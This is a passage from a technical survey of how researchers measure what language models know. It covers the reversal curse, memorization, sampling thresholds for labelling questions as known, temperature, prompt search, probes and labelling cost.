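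*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that rewording the training text does not fix the reversal curse, and that only reversing part or all of the training sentence helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that a larger crawl would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text a developer collects. The most famous facts appear on the web in both orders, but a lesser-known fact, such as where a band played its first gig, may appear in only one.

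### From training text to correct answer

These results support an argument against the training-data boundary that would hold even if every developer published its data. In its short form, exposure to a text does not imply that the model fits it, fitting a text does not imply that the model can extract an answer from it, and so exposure does not imply a correct answer. As it stands, this isn't quite valid, since exposure might lead to correct answers by some other route. A fuller version closes the gap:

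1. A model can train on a text and end up unable to reproduce it.
2. A model can reproduce a text and be unable to answer a question from it.
3. Some questions that a model gets wrong in one of these ways have answers in its training text.
4. So the presence of an answer in the training text does not guarantee that the model will give it.

Some evidence for the first premise comes from models trained on ordinary web text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. When they inserted these texts only during the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model no longer had them memorized at the end. The same number of copies also produced weaker memorization in models trained on 500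 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion.

Wei and colleagues also found support for the second premise. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with close to 100 per cent accuracy, even if its training data included just 16 copies of the biography. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt contained only the person's name. The models could generate a person's ID number when given the rest of the biography, but not from the name alone.

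Reproducing a text isn't firm evidence that a model was trained on that exact text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 passages that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had memorized, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The new model could still complete a significant share of them word for word. Many of the memorized texts were licences, which presumably exist on the web in thousands of slightly different versions.

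### Small models and artificial text

The failure on Anya Briar Forger may not generalize to commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were tiny and were trained on biographies generated from templates. A commercial model may be thousands of times larger, and the web contains many different accounts of Lincoln's life.

The second premise is only that the failure can happen, and one well-controlled case is enough to establish that. But a tester also wants to know how often it happens, and the objection has some force on that question. Allen-Zhu and Li provide some of the evidence for it. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training text, and left everyone else with a single biography. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on everyone else rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed.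 A real corpus describes many people repeatedly and in different words, so a model trained on it may learn to attach facts to names even when it sees a fact in only one form. However, the benefit depended on the added text being similar to the other biographies, and general text from Wikipedia and books did not have the same effect.

Later work on pretrained models is consistent with this. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training repeatedly on the same statement, the models could answer simple questions about the fact, which the small model trained from scratch mostly could not. But they had trouble applying the fact. Asked whether a Zorvathine container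 could hold liquid nitrogen, a model might state the melting behaviour correctly without concluding that the container would melt. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. When the models were trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model twenty facts in sequence and then tested it again on the earlier ones. In 54 cases with repeated statements, the model failed every question about the fact, yet the statement's log-probability kept a median of 69 per cent of its original increase. A tester who looked only at how well the model predicted the statement would have concluded that it remembered the fact.

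*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weakens the objection about artificial text. The study used 36 real documents: computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. The documents were newer than the training data of the OLMo 2 models tested, and the researchers searched that data with infini-gram to make sure it didn't contain them. In one experiment, they resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model and added either the original documents or retellings of them as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers, keeping the total amount of text the same.

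Training on the originals raised the average log-probability of the correct ending of a factual sentence from −16.3 to −10.0, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts rose only from 34.3 to 37.2 per cent. Training on the retellings alone raised the log-probability less, to −12.0, and accuracy more, to 42.3 per cent. The retellings contained the exact target phrases less often than the originals did, so repetition of those phrases does not explain the higher accuracy.

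These gains are far smaller than the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, and Lee and colleagues found that simple rewording helped only when the model processed small batches of text between adjustments to its parameters. That jump, the most dramatic result in this literature, therefore probably depends on its artificial setting. Larger models still needed variety. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the retellings, and the advantage grew with size up to 32 billion parameters. Berglund and colleagues found equally poor results on reversal in models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

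Developers of production models have begun to act on these findings. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test, motivated by Allen-Zhu and Li's work, in which adding questions to repeated source texts raised a Wikipedia-based factual score by 3.2 per cent, and adding both questions and rewrites raised it by 6.9 per cent. The developers then rewrote only their most useful sources for longer pretraining runs, and the expected gains did not appear. They extended the rewriting to all their factual web documents, and credit it, along with better collection and filtering, for most of the final model's gains on factual questions.

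A commercial model's training data probably states Lincoln's birthplace in so many wordings and orders that the gap between reciting and answering hardly matters for that fact. The gap should matter most for long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text and may appear in only one form. Testers also need a boundary most for these facts, since few people would doubt that a leading model knows where Lincoln was born. If a search of the training data found a single page about the Boardwalk gig, a tester using the training-data boundary would count the question among those the model should answer, and the model might well get it wrong.

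## Labelling a question known by the share of correct answers

External approximation means asking the model several times who played at the Boardwalk and counting the right answers, instead of searching for a page about the gig. Yang and colleagues first sort each answer into one of three types.

### Sorting the answers

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ one of the model's answers to it. A function $c$ gives each answer a number:

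$$c(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ amounts to "I don't know"}\end{cases}$$

An answer scores −1 if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not able to" or "not familiar with". Any other answer scores 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, though this test is sometimes wrong.

The numbers only label the response types, so the −1 for "I don't know" doesn't make it worse than a wrong answer. They are convenient to multiply by a second function, $k(x)$, which equals 1 if the model knows the answer to $x$ and −1 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues count a response as honest if $k(x)\cdot c(x,y)=1$, which happens when the model correctly answers a question it knows or says "I don't know" to one it doesn't. A wrong answer always makes the product 0, and a correct answer to a question the model doesn't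 know makes it −1, so neither counts as honest.

All of this depends on having a good $k$. The simplest version asks the question once and sets $k$ to 1 if the answer is right, but with sampling, the next answer might be different. So Yang and colleagues draw $m$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_m$, and calculate the expected accuracy:

$$\text{expected accuracy}(x)=\frac{\text{number of } y_i \text{ with } c(x,y_i)=1}{m}$$

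Despite its name, this score is the share of correct answers that the tester observed. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both lower it. If two models are each right four times out of ten, and one declines the other six times while the other makes something up, both get 0.4, although most users would much prefer the first.

One of the paper's examples is a trivia question about which conductor was married to one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. The answer is Daniel Barenboim, who married the cellist Jacqueline du Pré. At temperature 0, Meta's Llama 2 chat model answered Sir John Gielgud and said he was married to Elizabeth Taylor. Three answers at temperature 1 named Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis. The Davis answer said he was married to du Pré, so the model had apparently learned something relevant, but the answer still scores 0. The expected accuracy on these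 three samples is 0.

### From a share to a label

The main version of $k$ compares the expected accuracy with a known threshold, $\tau$:

$$k(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if expected accuracy}(x)\geq\tau\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and set $\tau$ to 0.1, so a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly at least once.

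Their training data gives some idea of how lenient this is. They chose 8,000 questions so that the model had answered about half correctly at temperature 0. But only around a quarter of the 8,000 had answers that the model could "hardly be expected to know". If these are the questions that the model got wrong on all ten attempts, as seems likely, then at least half of the questions it got wrong at temperature 0 were labelled "known".

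A second version labels each answer instead of each question, so that $k(x,y_i)$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other.

If the model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, the training data contains the question ten times, nine times with a correct answer and once with "I don't know". This avoids choosing a threshold and preserves the difference between a question the model gets right nine times and one it gets right twice. But it makes the training data ten times larger, and it doesn't help someone who needs a single verdict on each question.

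### Lenient and strict thresholds

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used nearly the same procedure. They also drew ten answers at temperature 1, but set the threshold to 1.0, so all ten had to be correct. If the model gets a question right between one and nine times out of ten, Yang and colleagues label the question known, while Cheng and colleagues label it unknown.

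Others set a threshold in between. Aijaz and colleagues call a fact known if at least 75 per cent of eight answers are correct, which normally means six, weak if at least 25 per cent are correct, and unknown below that. One correct answer in eight therefore leaves a fact unknown, while one in ten is enough for Yang and colleagues to call it known. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven of ten answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leaves out questions with four, five or six correct answers.

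The strict threshold excludes many questions that a model usually gets right. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model knew 45 per cent of their TriviaQA test questions by this threshold. When Yang and colleagues took a single answer per question at temperature 0 from a model of the same name and size, it got 69 per cent of their TriviaQA questions right. The two teams used different prompts and graded answers differently, so the 24-point gap is only a rough guide to how many questions the threshold excludes. Still, a good part of the gap probably consists of questions that the model would answer correctly for an ordinary user but cannot get right ten times in a row.

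### What ten answers can establish

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, ten answers would give only a rough estimate of how often the model is right. Let $p$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of correct answers that a tester would find after asking the same question, with the same settings, an enormous number of times. Each draw is independent of the others, so the chance of getting exactly $j$ correct answers out of $m$ is

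$$P(j)=\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}$$

The lenient rule labels a question known if at least one of ten answers is correct. If the model's true success rate on the question is $p$, the chance of that label is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. When $p = 0.05$, this is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent, so a tester would quite often record a question as known even though the model gets it wrong 19 times in 20.

Under the strict rule, a question is labelled known with probability $p^{10}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that question. If the success rate is 0.9, the question gets the label only about 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The table gives the chance that a question counts as known under four rules.

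| True success rate | At least 1 of 10 correct | At least 6 of 8 correct | At least 7 of 10 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 14% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 88% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 35% |
| 95% | 100% | 99% | 99.9% | 60% |

The lenient rule produces erratic labels for questions the model rarely gets right, and the strict rule does so for questions it nearly always gets right. The middle rules are erratic for questions with an intermediate share of correct answers, which seems preferable because the right label for those questions is least clear.

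How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The model gets each of 100 questions right nine times in ten, and each of the other 900 right one time in fifty. The lenient rule labels all of the first group known, along with about 165 of the second, so 62 per cent of the known labels go to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. The strict rule labels almost none of the 900 known, but it also misses about 65 of the 100 that the model usually gets right. These proportions are invented but plausible, since between 67 and 93 per cent of the long-tail facts were unknown to the five models that Aijaz and colleagues tested, depending on the model and the language.

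A run of failures is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. If a model fails $m$ times in $m$ attempts, the highest success rate that is compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence comes from solving $(1-p)^m=0.05$:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/m}$$

For eight failures in eight attempts, this gives 31 per cent. A model that gets a question right almost a third of the time will still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. For ten failures in ten attempts, the limit is 26 per cent. By the same arithmetic, ten correct answers in ten rule out only success rates below 74 per cent, so even the strict rule doesn't establish that the model is nearly always right.

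In a collection of obscure facts, most questions with eight failures probably have a success rate close to zero, far below 31 per cent, but we can't identify the exceptions from the eight failures.

More samples help, but slowly. The standard error of the expected accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

which for a success rate of 0.5 is about 0.16 with ten samples and 0.08 with forty. Extra samples also affect some rules in odd ways. With 100 samples, a threshold of 0.1 requires ten correct answers instead of one, and the chance that our question with a 5 per cent success rate counts as known falls from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent. That is an improvement. But a rule that every answer must be correct gets harder to pass as the tester asks more often. A question with a 90 per cent success rate passes 35 per cent of the time with ten samples and 12 per cent of the time with twenty, and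 with enough samples it would practically never pass.

The lenient rule would make more sense in a field like programming, where a programmer can run each attempt and keep the one that works. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) studies tasks where a model makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if at least one is correct, which is the lenient rule when $K$ is ten. But someone who asks a model about the Boardwalk ten times and gets ten different bands can't tell from those answers that Oasis is the correct one.

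### Four categories instead of two

A single threshold groups a question that the model gets right once in ten attempts with either the questions it always gets right or those it never gets right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use a graded scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They developed it to find out what happens when developers fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't know.

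They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had only been pretrained. Such a model may not respond to a question with an answer, so they put four example questions and answers first, which is called a 4-shot prompt. Before asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does, for instance, they listed the occupations of four other people in the same format. The choice of examples affected the model's answer, so they made ten different 4-shot prompts for each type of question.

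For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5, drawing each token from the 40 most probable. That makes 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones, or 170 for every question. Let $P_0$ be the share of greedy answers that are correct and $P_{0.5}$ the share of sampled answers. The categories are:

| Category | Definition | Example question | Correct answer | Share of questions |
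|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_0=1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | $0<P_0<1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_0=0$ and $P_{0.5}>0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | $P_0=0$ and $P_{0.5}=0$ | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but each question is asked with ten different sets of examples, so the answers can vary. With some sets, the model correctly gave Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District, and with others it gave Belmopan, the capital of Belize.

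The greedy answers matter more than the sampled ones. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model should consistently give the right answer to a question it knows, and greedy decoding shows which answer the model favours. The sampled answers are used only to separate WeaklyKnown from Unknown, so the categories don't always rank questions by expected accuracy. Suppose that, under all ten prompts, the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5. Every greedy answer is wrong, so the question is WeaklyKnown, even though close to a third of the sampled answers may be right. Another question could be MaybeKnown because of a single correct greedy answer, even if hardly any of its sampled answers are correct.

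The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is more lenient than any of the rules above. A model that answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time has about an 80 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer in 160 attempts, compared with 10 per cent in ten attempts. Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. That is plausible for a question about who founded Science of Mind, but less convincing for one about someone's occupation, where a model could easily guess "journalist" by going through common jobs.

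The Unknown label is better supported by 160 sampled answers than it would be by ten. If all 160 are wrong, the success rate, averaged over the ten prompts, is at most about 2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Gekhman and colleagues also checked the label by fine-tuning the model on other questions, after which it got no more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions right. That figure was higher when they used fewer than ten prompts to assign the labels, so the model could learn to answer some of the questions it had failed.

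Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used a simplified version of Gekhman and colleagues' method on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the ten 4-shot prompts but dropped the WeaklyKnown category, so a question was Unknown if the model failed on all ten prompts. Of 21,036 questions, 14,373 were Unknown, 3,931 MaybeKnown and 2,732 HighlyKnown. With more sampling, some of the Unknown questions would presumably have become WeaklyKnown. If Gekhman and colleagues had also dropped the WeaklyKnown category, their share of Unknown questions would have risen from 36 to 53 per cent with no change in the model.

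### Temperature

A model's success rate on a question depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose an answer is a single token and, at temperature 1, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and one wrong answer 0.9. The temperature formula from the first section gives the right answer a probability of 0.04 at temperature 0.7 and 0.01 at 0.5. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten samples therefore falls from 65 per cent at temperature 1 to 35 per cent at 0.7 and 12 per cent at 0.5.

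If we swap the two probabilities, so that the right answer has 0.9, lowering the temperature raises the chance of ten correct answers in ten from 35 to 65 to 88 per cent. So a lower temperature makes a question less likely to pass the lenient rule if the model favours a wrong answer, and more likely to pass the strict rule if it favours the right one. In both cases the labels get closer to those a single greedy answer would give.

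Orly and colleagues measured this effect on real models by drawing about 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer is right, the success rate starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If the greedy answer is wrong, the rate starts at 0, climbs to a peak at some positive temperature and then falls. For some fairly easy questions, the peak comes at a temperature very close to zero. The questions were about programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe, so factual questions may not follow the same patterns. But their success rates must also start at 0 or 1, because greedy decoding gives only one answer, which is either right or wrong.

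The temperature may matter much less for a model's overall score. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 long-tail questions and found that the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each of four models. This is reassuring for ranking models, but the individual labels may still have changed, since a model could lose some questions and gain about as many others.

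Testers also often remove unlikely tokens before sampling, which can matter as much as the temperature. Cheng and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, a setting known as top-p. If one token has a probability above 0.9, the model always picks it. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.92 would therefore pass their strict rule every time, whereas without this setting it would pass only 43 per cent of the time. This makes their rule somewhat less strict than it sounds. The success rate in the binomial formula has to be the rate after trimming, and two teams that both report ten samples may be measuring different things if they trim differently.

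### Averaging over prompts or searching for the best one

Yang and colleagues put each question to the model in only one wording, so extra samples can't show what would happen with another prompt.

Gekhman and colleagues partly address this problem by using ten sets of examples. The choice of examples seems to matter a great deal for some types of question. When the question was what type of music an artist plays, only 3 per cent of the training questions were HighlyKnown and 45 per cent were MaybeKnown, so for nearly half of these artists the model was right with some sets of examples and wrong with others. But the wording of the question never changed, so SliCK doesn't test whether the model would still answer correctly if the question were rephrased.

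Suppose a tester does try $n$ different prompts and finds a success rate $p_i$ for each. One policy is to average them and call the question known if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\geq\tau$$

Yin and colleagues take the opposite approach and count only the best prompt, so that the question is known if

$$\max_i\, p_i>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5. If a model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 10 per cent of the time with four others, the average is 0.26 and the maximum is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the question is unknown under the first policy and known under the second. A tester who picked one wording at random would have a one in five chance of finding the good one.

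To find the best prompt, Yin and colleagues use the automatic search mentioned in the first section. It begins with an ordinary phrasing $Q$ and turns its words into lists of numbers, which a program can adjust in small steps. At each step, the program changes the prompt $X$ to reduce

$$\Phi(X)=L(X,A)+\lambda_1R(X,Q)+\lambda_2\,\delta(X)$$

The first term, $L$, is large when the model is unlikely to produce the correct answer $A$ anywhere in its output. $R$ measures how much the new prompt differs in meaning from the original, by comparing the model's internal states for the two. The last term, $\delta$, grows as the numbers move away from those of real words. When the numbers for one word come close enough to those of an actual token, the program replaces them with that token. Most successful searches take no more than 15 rounds.

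The search had a large effect on a second collection, KAssess, as it did on the facts in the first section. Llama 2 got 24 per cent right with one phrasing, 50 per cent when a correct answer to any of the available paraphrases counted, and 70 per cent with the search. The choice of policy can also change how two models compare. On the first collection, the small, older GPT-2 got 9 per cent right with one phrasing and GPT-J got 23 per cent. With the search, they got 48 and 56 per cent. Yin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 had learned a fair amount but was unusually sensitive to wording.

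The restriction on meaning is essential because a search that can get a model to say almost anything doesn't measure what the model knows. *AutoPrompt*, the earlier search method, has no such restriction. When Yin and colleagues ran it on false facts, it got Llama 2 to produce the false answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for their own method.

Even with the restriction, three students who checked 200 examples judged that only 80.5 to 86.2 per cent of the new prompts, depending on the model, kept the original meaning. A prompt that keeps the meaning may still contain a hint. In one case, the search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", for which the answer was indigo, to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". Yin and colleagues list this as a case where the new prompt leaves the model room to reason. But the word "dye" greatly narrows the possible answers,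 and a model that had never learned anything about the plant might well guess indigo.

Searching for the best prompt also requires the correct answer and access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't do it on a closed model, and users who don't already know the answer can't do it at all. The best prompt therefore suits a researcher who wants to know whether a fact is anywhere in the model. Averaging over prompts is better for predicting whether the model will answer the next person correctly, provided the tester's prompts resemble what people type.

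### What a threshold should depend on

The choice between thresholds such as 0.1 and 1.0 depends on which errors someone minds more, because none of the thresholds above follows from the meaning of "know". Cheng and colleagues make the same point when they describe a high threshold as conservative and a low one as aggressive.

The cost of a wrong answer gives a way to choose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model is right with probability $p$, its average score for answering is

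$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. So the model should answer if its chance of being right exceeds $t$, and otherwise decline.

A tester can also work backwards from a threshold to the relative harm of a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. At 0.9, a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right answer is good. At 0.1, the threshold Yang and colleagues use, it is only a ninth as bad, which might suit a pub quiz but hardly a medical question. A threshold of 1.0 implies that no number of right answers could make up for a single wrong one. A tester can't use the strict rule to show that a model meets this last threshold, because ten correct answers are compatible with a success rate as low as 74 per cent.

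This calculation assumes that users will get the same success rate as the test, which often isn't true. Yang and colleagues label questions using answers at temperature 1, then evaluate their trained models at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Suppose the model gives the right one-word answer 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. If the other 60 per cent is spread over six wrong answers at 10 per cent each, greedy decoding will always give the right answer. If it all goes to one wrong answer, greedy decoding will always be wrong. The expected accuracy is 0.4 in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. A developer who plans to use greedy decoding would do better to test with it, over a range of wordings, and set the threshold on the share of wordings that get the right answer.

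The threshold can also depend on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to compare a model's internal states on known and unknown questions needs two clearly separate groups and can discard the doubtful cases, as *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* does. A developer can't discard them, because users will ask those questions too. Cheng and colleagues labelled the same questions at every threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 and trained one model on all the results, with an instruction in each prompt indicating which threshold applied. Whoever deploys the model can then ask for more or less caution without retraining it.

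## What the labels cost and what can replace repeated sampling

Asking one question ten times costs almost nothing, but a developer with a million questions has to pay for ten million answers and may spend much of that money on facts the model never gets right. Aijaz and colleagues recorded what their labels cost and calculated how few answers would have been enough.

### A map of 791,060 facts

They built their questions from a July 2025 copy of Arabic Wikipedia. They used GLM-5.2, a language model they did not test, to turn the articles into 791,060 facts, mostly about Arab culture. Each fact came with a question in Arabic, a separately written question in English, and the Wikipedia sentence that supports the answer. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, where "B" stands for billion parameters. Each model answered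 every question eight times at temperature 0.7, for a total of about 12.7 million answers per model.

With cut-offs of 75 and 25 per cent, a fact counts as known with six correct answers and as weak with two. Even among the tenth of the facts with the most popular Wikipedia pages, at least 58 per cent counted as unknown for each model.

Eight new answers were drawn from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma for each of 5,004 facts to check whether the labels would change. The label stayed the same for 98.9 per cent of the unknown facts and 93.3 per cent of the known facts, but only 59.6 per cent of the weak facts.

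The weak label is unstable partly because of chance. If a model gets a fact right a quarter of the time, the binomial formula gives a 63 per cent chance of two to five correct answers in eight, which makes the fact weak. In nearly all other cases, the fact is labelled unknown. Even at a success rate of one half, the chance of the weak label is only 82 per cent, so a weak label mostly means that eight answers were too few to decide.

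The experiments took about 9,950 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips in total. The table gives the approximate time a machine with eight of these chips takes to generate eight answers to every question. It also shows how often one, two or four answers gave the same label as all eight, for facts that were known or weak.

| Model | Hours for the full set | Same label with 1 answer | With 2 answers | With 4 answers |
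|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 57% | 75% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39 | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 79% | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 250–350 | 61% | 76% | 89% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 250–350 | 63% | 77% | 89% |

Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss took so much longer because they write out their reasoning before each answer. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did the same, its time rose from 39 hours to about 140.

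### Why one answer finds most of the unknowns

For unknown facts, a single answer gave the same label as all eight at least 98.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that one answer can replace eight. An unknown fact has at most one correct answer in eight, so an answer picked at random from the eight is nearly always wrong. A tester who called every fact unknown, without asking the model anything, would match all of these labels.

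A more useful measure is precision, which is how often a fact is really unknown when the single answer is wrong. It was between 91 and 97 per cent, depending on the model. Calling every fact unknown would have been right 71 to 88 per cent of the time, so the single answer adds information.

A single answer can't identify a weak fact, though, because the share of correct answers is either 0 or 100 per cent, so every fact comes out as unknown or known. With two answers, the share can be 50 per cent, which counts as weak, but many weak facts still come out as unknown or known. With four answers, one or two correct makes a fact weak and three or four makes it known, and agreement with the labels from eight answers reaches about 90 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the smaller samples do, because each is part of the eight answers it is compared with.

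A tester can therefore ask every question once and sample more answers only for the facts that this first answer doesn't mark as unknown. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that this would cut the time for the smaller Gemma from 39 hours to 7. The saving is only two- to threefold for the reasoning models, which have more facts that need further answers.

The drawback is that a model with a 25 per cent success rate on a fact will get the first question wrong three times in four, and the fact is then not tested again. The procedure therefore loses facts that the model can nearly recall, which is a serious problem for someone looking for them but hardly matters to a developer who wants a list of questions the model should decline.

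### Predicting success before the model answers

Once trained, a probe works without the model generating any answers. The model processes the question, and the probe reads the model's internal state at the point where the answer would begin.

The approach goes back to Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They gave a model only the name of a person or thing, in the phrase "This document describes ...", and took the internal state at the end of the name from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. If $z$ is the average of those states, their probe predicts the share of questions about the subject that the model will get right as

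$$f(z)=\sigma(\theta\cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained and tested it on 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. For subjects outside the training set, the correlation between prediction and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.32 for the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. The probe gives one score per subject, however, so it might show that a model knows a lot about Oasis without showing whether it knows where they first played.

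Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on individual questions and measured them by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen known fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Their probes reached 0.95 for Llama, 0.92 for the smaller Gemma and 0.89 for the larger one. Question length or popularity alone gave no more than 0.60, so the probes were not just detecting short questions or famous subjects.

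This was an easy version of the task. The test set contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, left out every weak fact, and took its unknown facts only from those with no correct answers in eight. Known facts are rare in the full collection, which makes a probe's "known" labels less reliable in a way that AUC doesn't show. Suppose there are 100 known facts and 900 unknown ones, and a probe classifies 85 per cent of each group correctly, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93 if the scores in each group follow similar bell curves. The probe will label 220 facts known, but 135 of them will be unknown. Of the 780 it labels unknown, only 15 will be known.

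Such a probe is still useful for a first pass, because the tester can draw four answers for each of the 220 facts and skip the rest. That takes 880 answers, compared with 8,000 for drawing eight per fact across the whole collection. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that the same procedure would cut the smaller Gemma's time from 39 hours to about 3, but they have not tested it on the full collection with the weak facts included.

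A probe needs labelled questions to learn from, though perhaps not many. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the average internal state for trivia questions that a model got right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. They scored a new question with internal state $h$ by how far it lies along the line from one to the other:

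$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint. The probe worked reasonably well with 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with 48,540. It carried over from trivia to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but on mathematical word problems it did little better than guessing.

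A classifier given only the text of the question did slightly better on the trivia questions than the probe, which uses the model's internal state. So some of what a probe detects may be how hard a question is for models in general. The text classifier did clearly worse than the probe on the other factual subjects, which suggests that the internal state also contains information specific to this model.

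Probes may help least with models that reason at length, for which repeated sampling takes the most compute. Aijaz and colleagues fitted probes only to Llama and the two Gemmas. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports weaker results for a model that reasons at length. On gpt-oss 20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64, though a non-linear probe reached 0.76.

### Borrowing another model's unknowns

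If someone has already labelled the same questions for a different model, a tester can start from those labels. Aijaz and colleagues took the facts labelled unknown for one model and assumed that a model from another developer would not know them either. This assumption was right 76 to 99 per cent of the time.

Most of that comes from the base rate, because nearly every fact in the collection is unknown to every model. Using the other model's labels improved precision by 4 to 22 percentage points over labeling every fact unknown.

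The same caution applies to their conclusion that ignorance is shared and knowledge is private. They measured the overlap between two models' sets of facts, $A$ and $B$, by the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts in Arabic and English, and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. Chance alone can produce such a gap. If two models each fail to know a random 90 per cent of the facts, their unknown sets will overlap by $0.81/0.99$, or 0.82, and their known sets by only $0.01/0.19$, or 0.05. Relative to chance, the overlap was stronger for known facts. In Arabic, Aijaz and colleagues found that it was 5 to 12 times what chance would produce, compared with only 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown facts. The raw overlap is still the relevant number for someone who wants a quick list of likely unknowns, but the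 list would be much less reliable for a collection of well-known facts.

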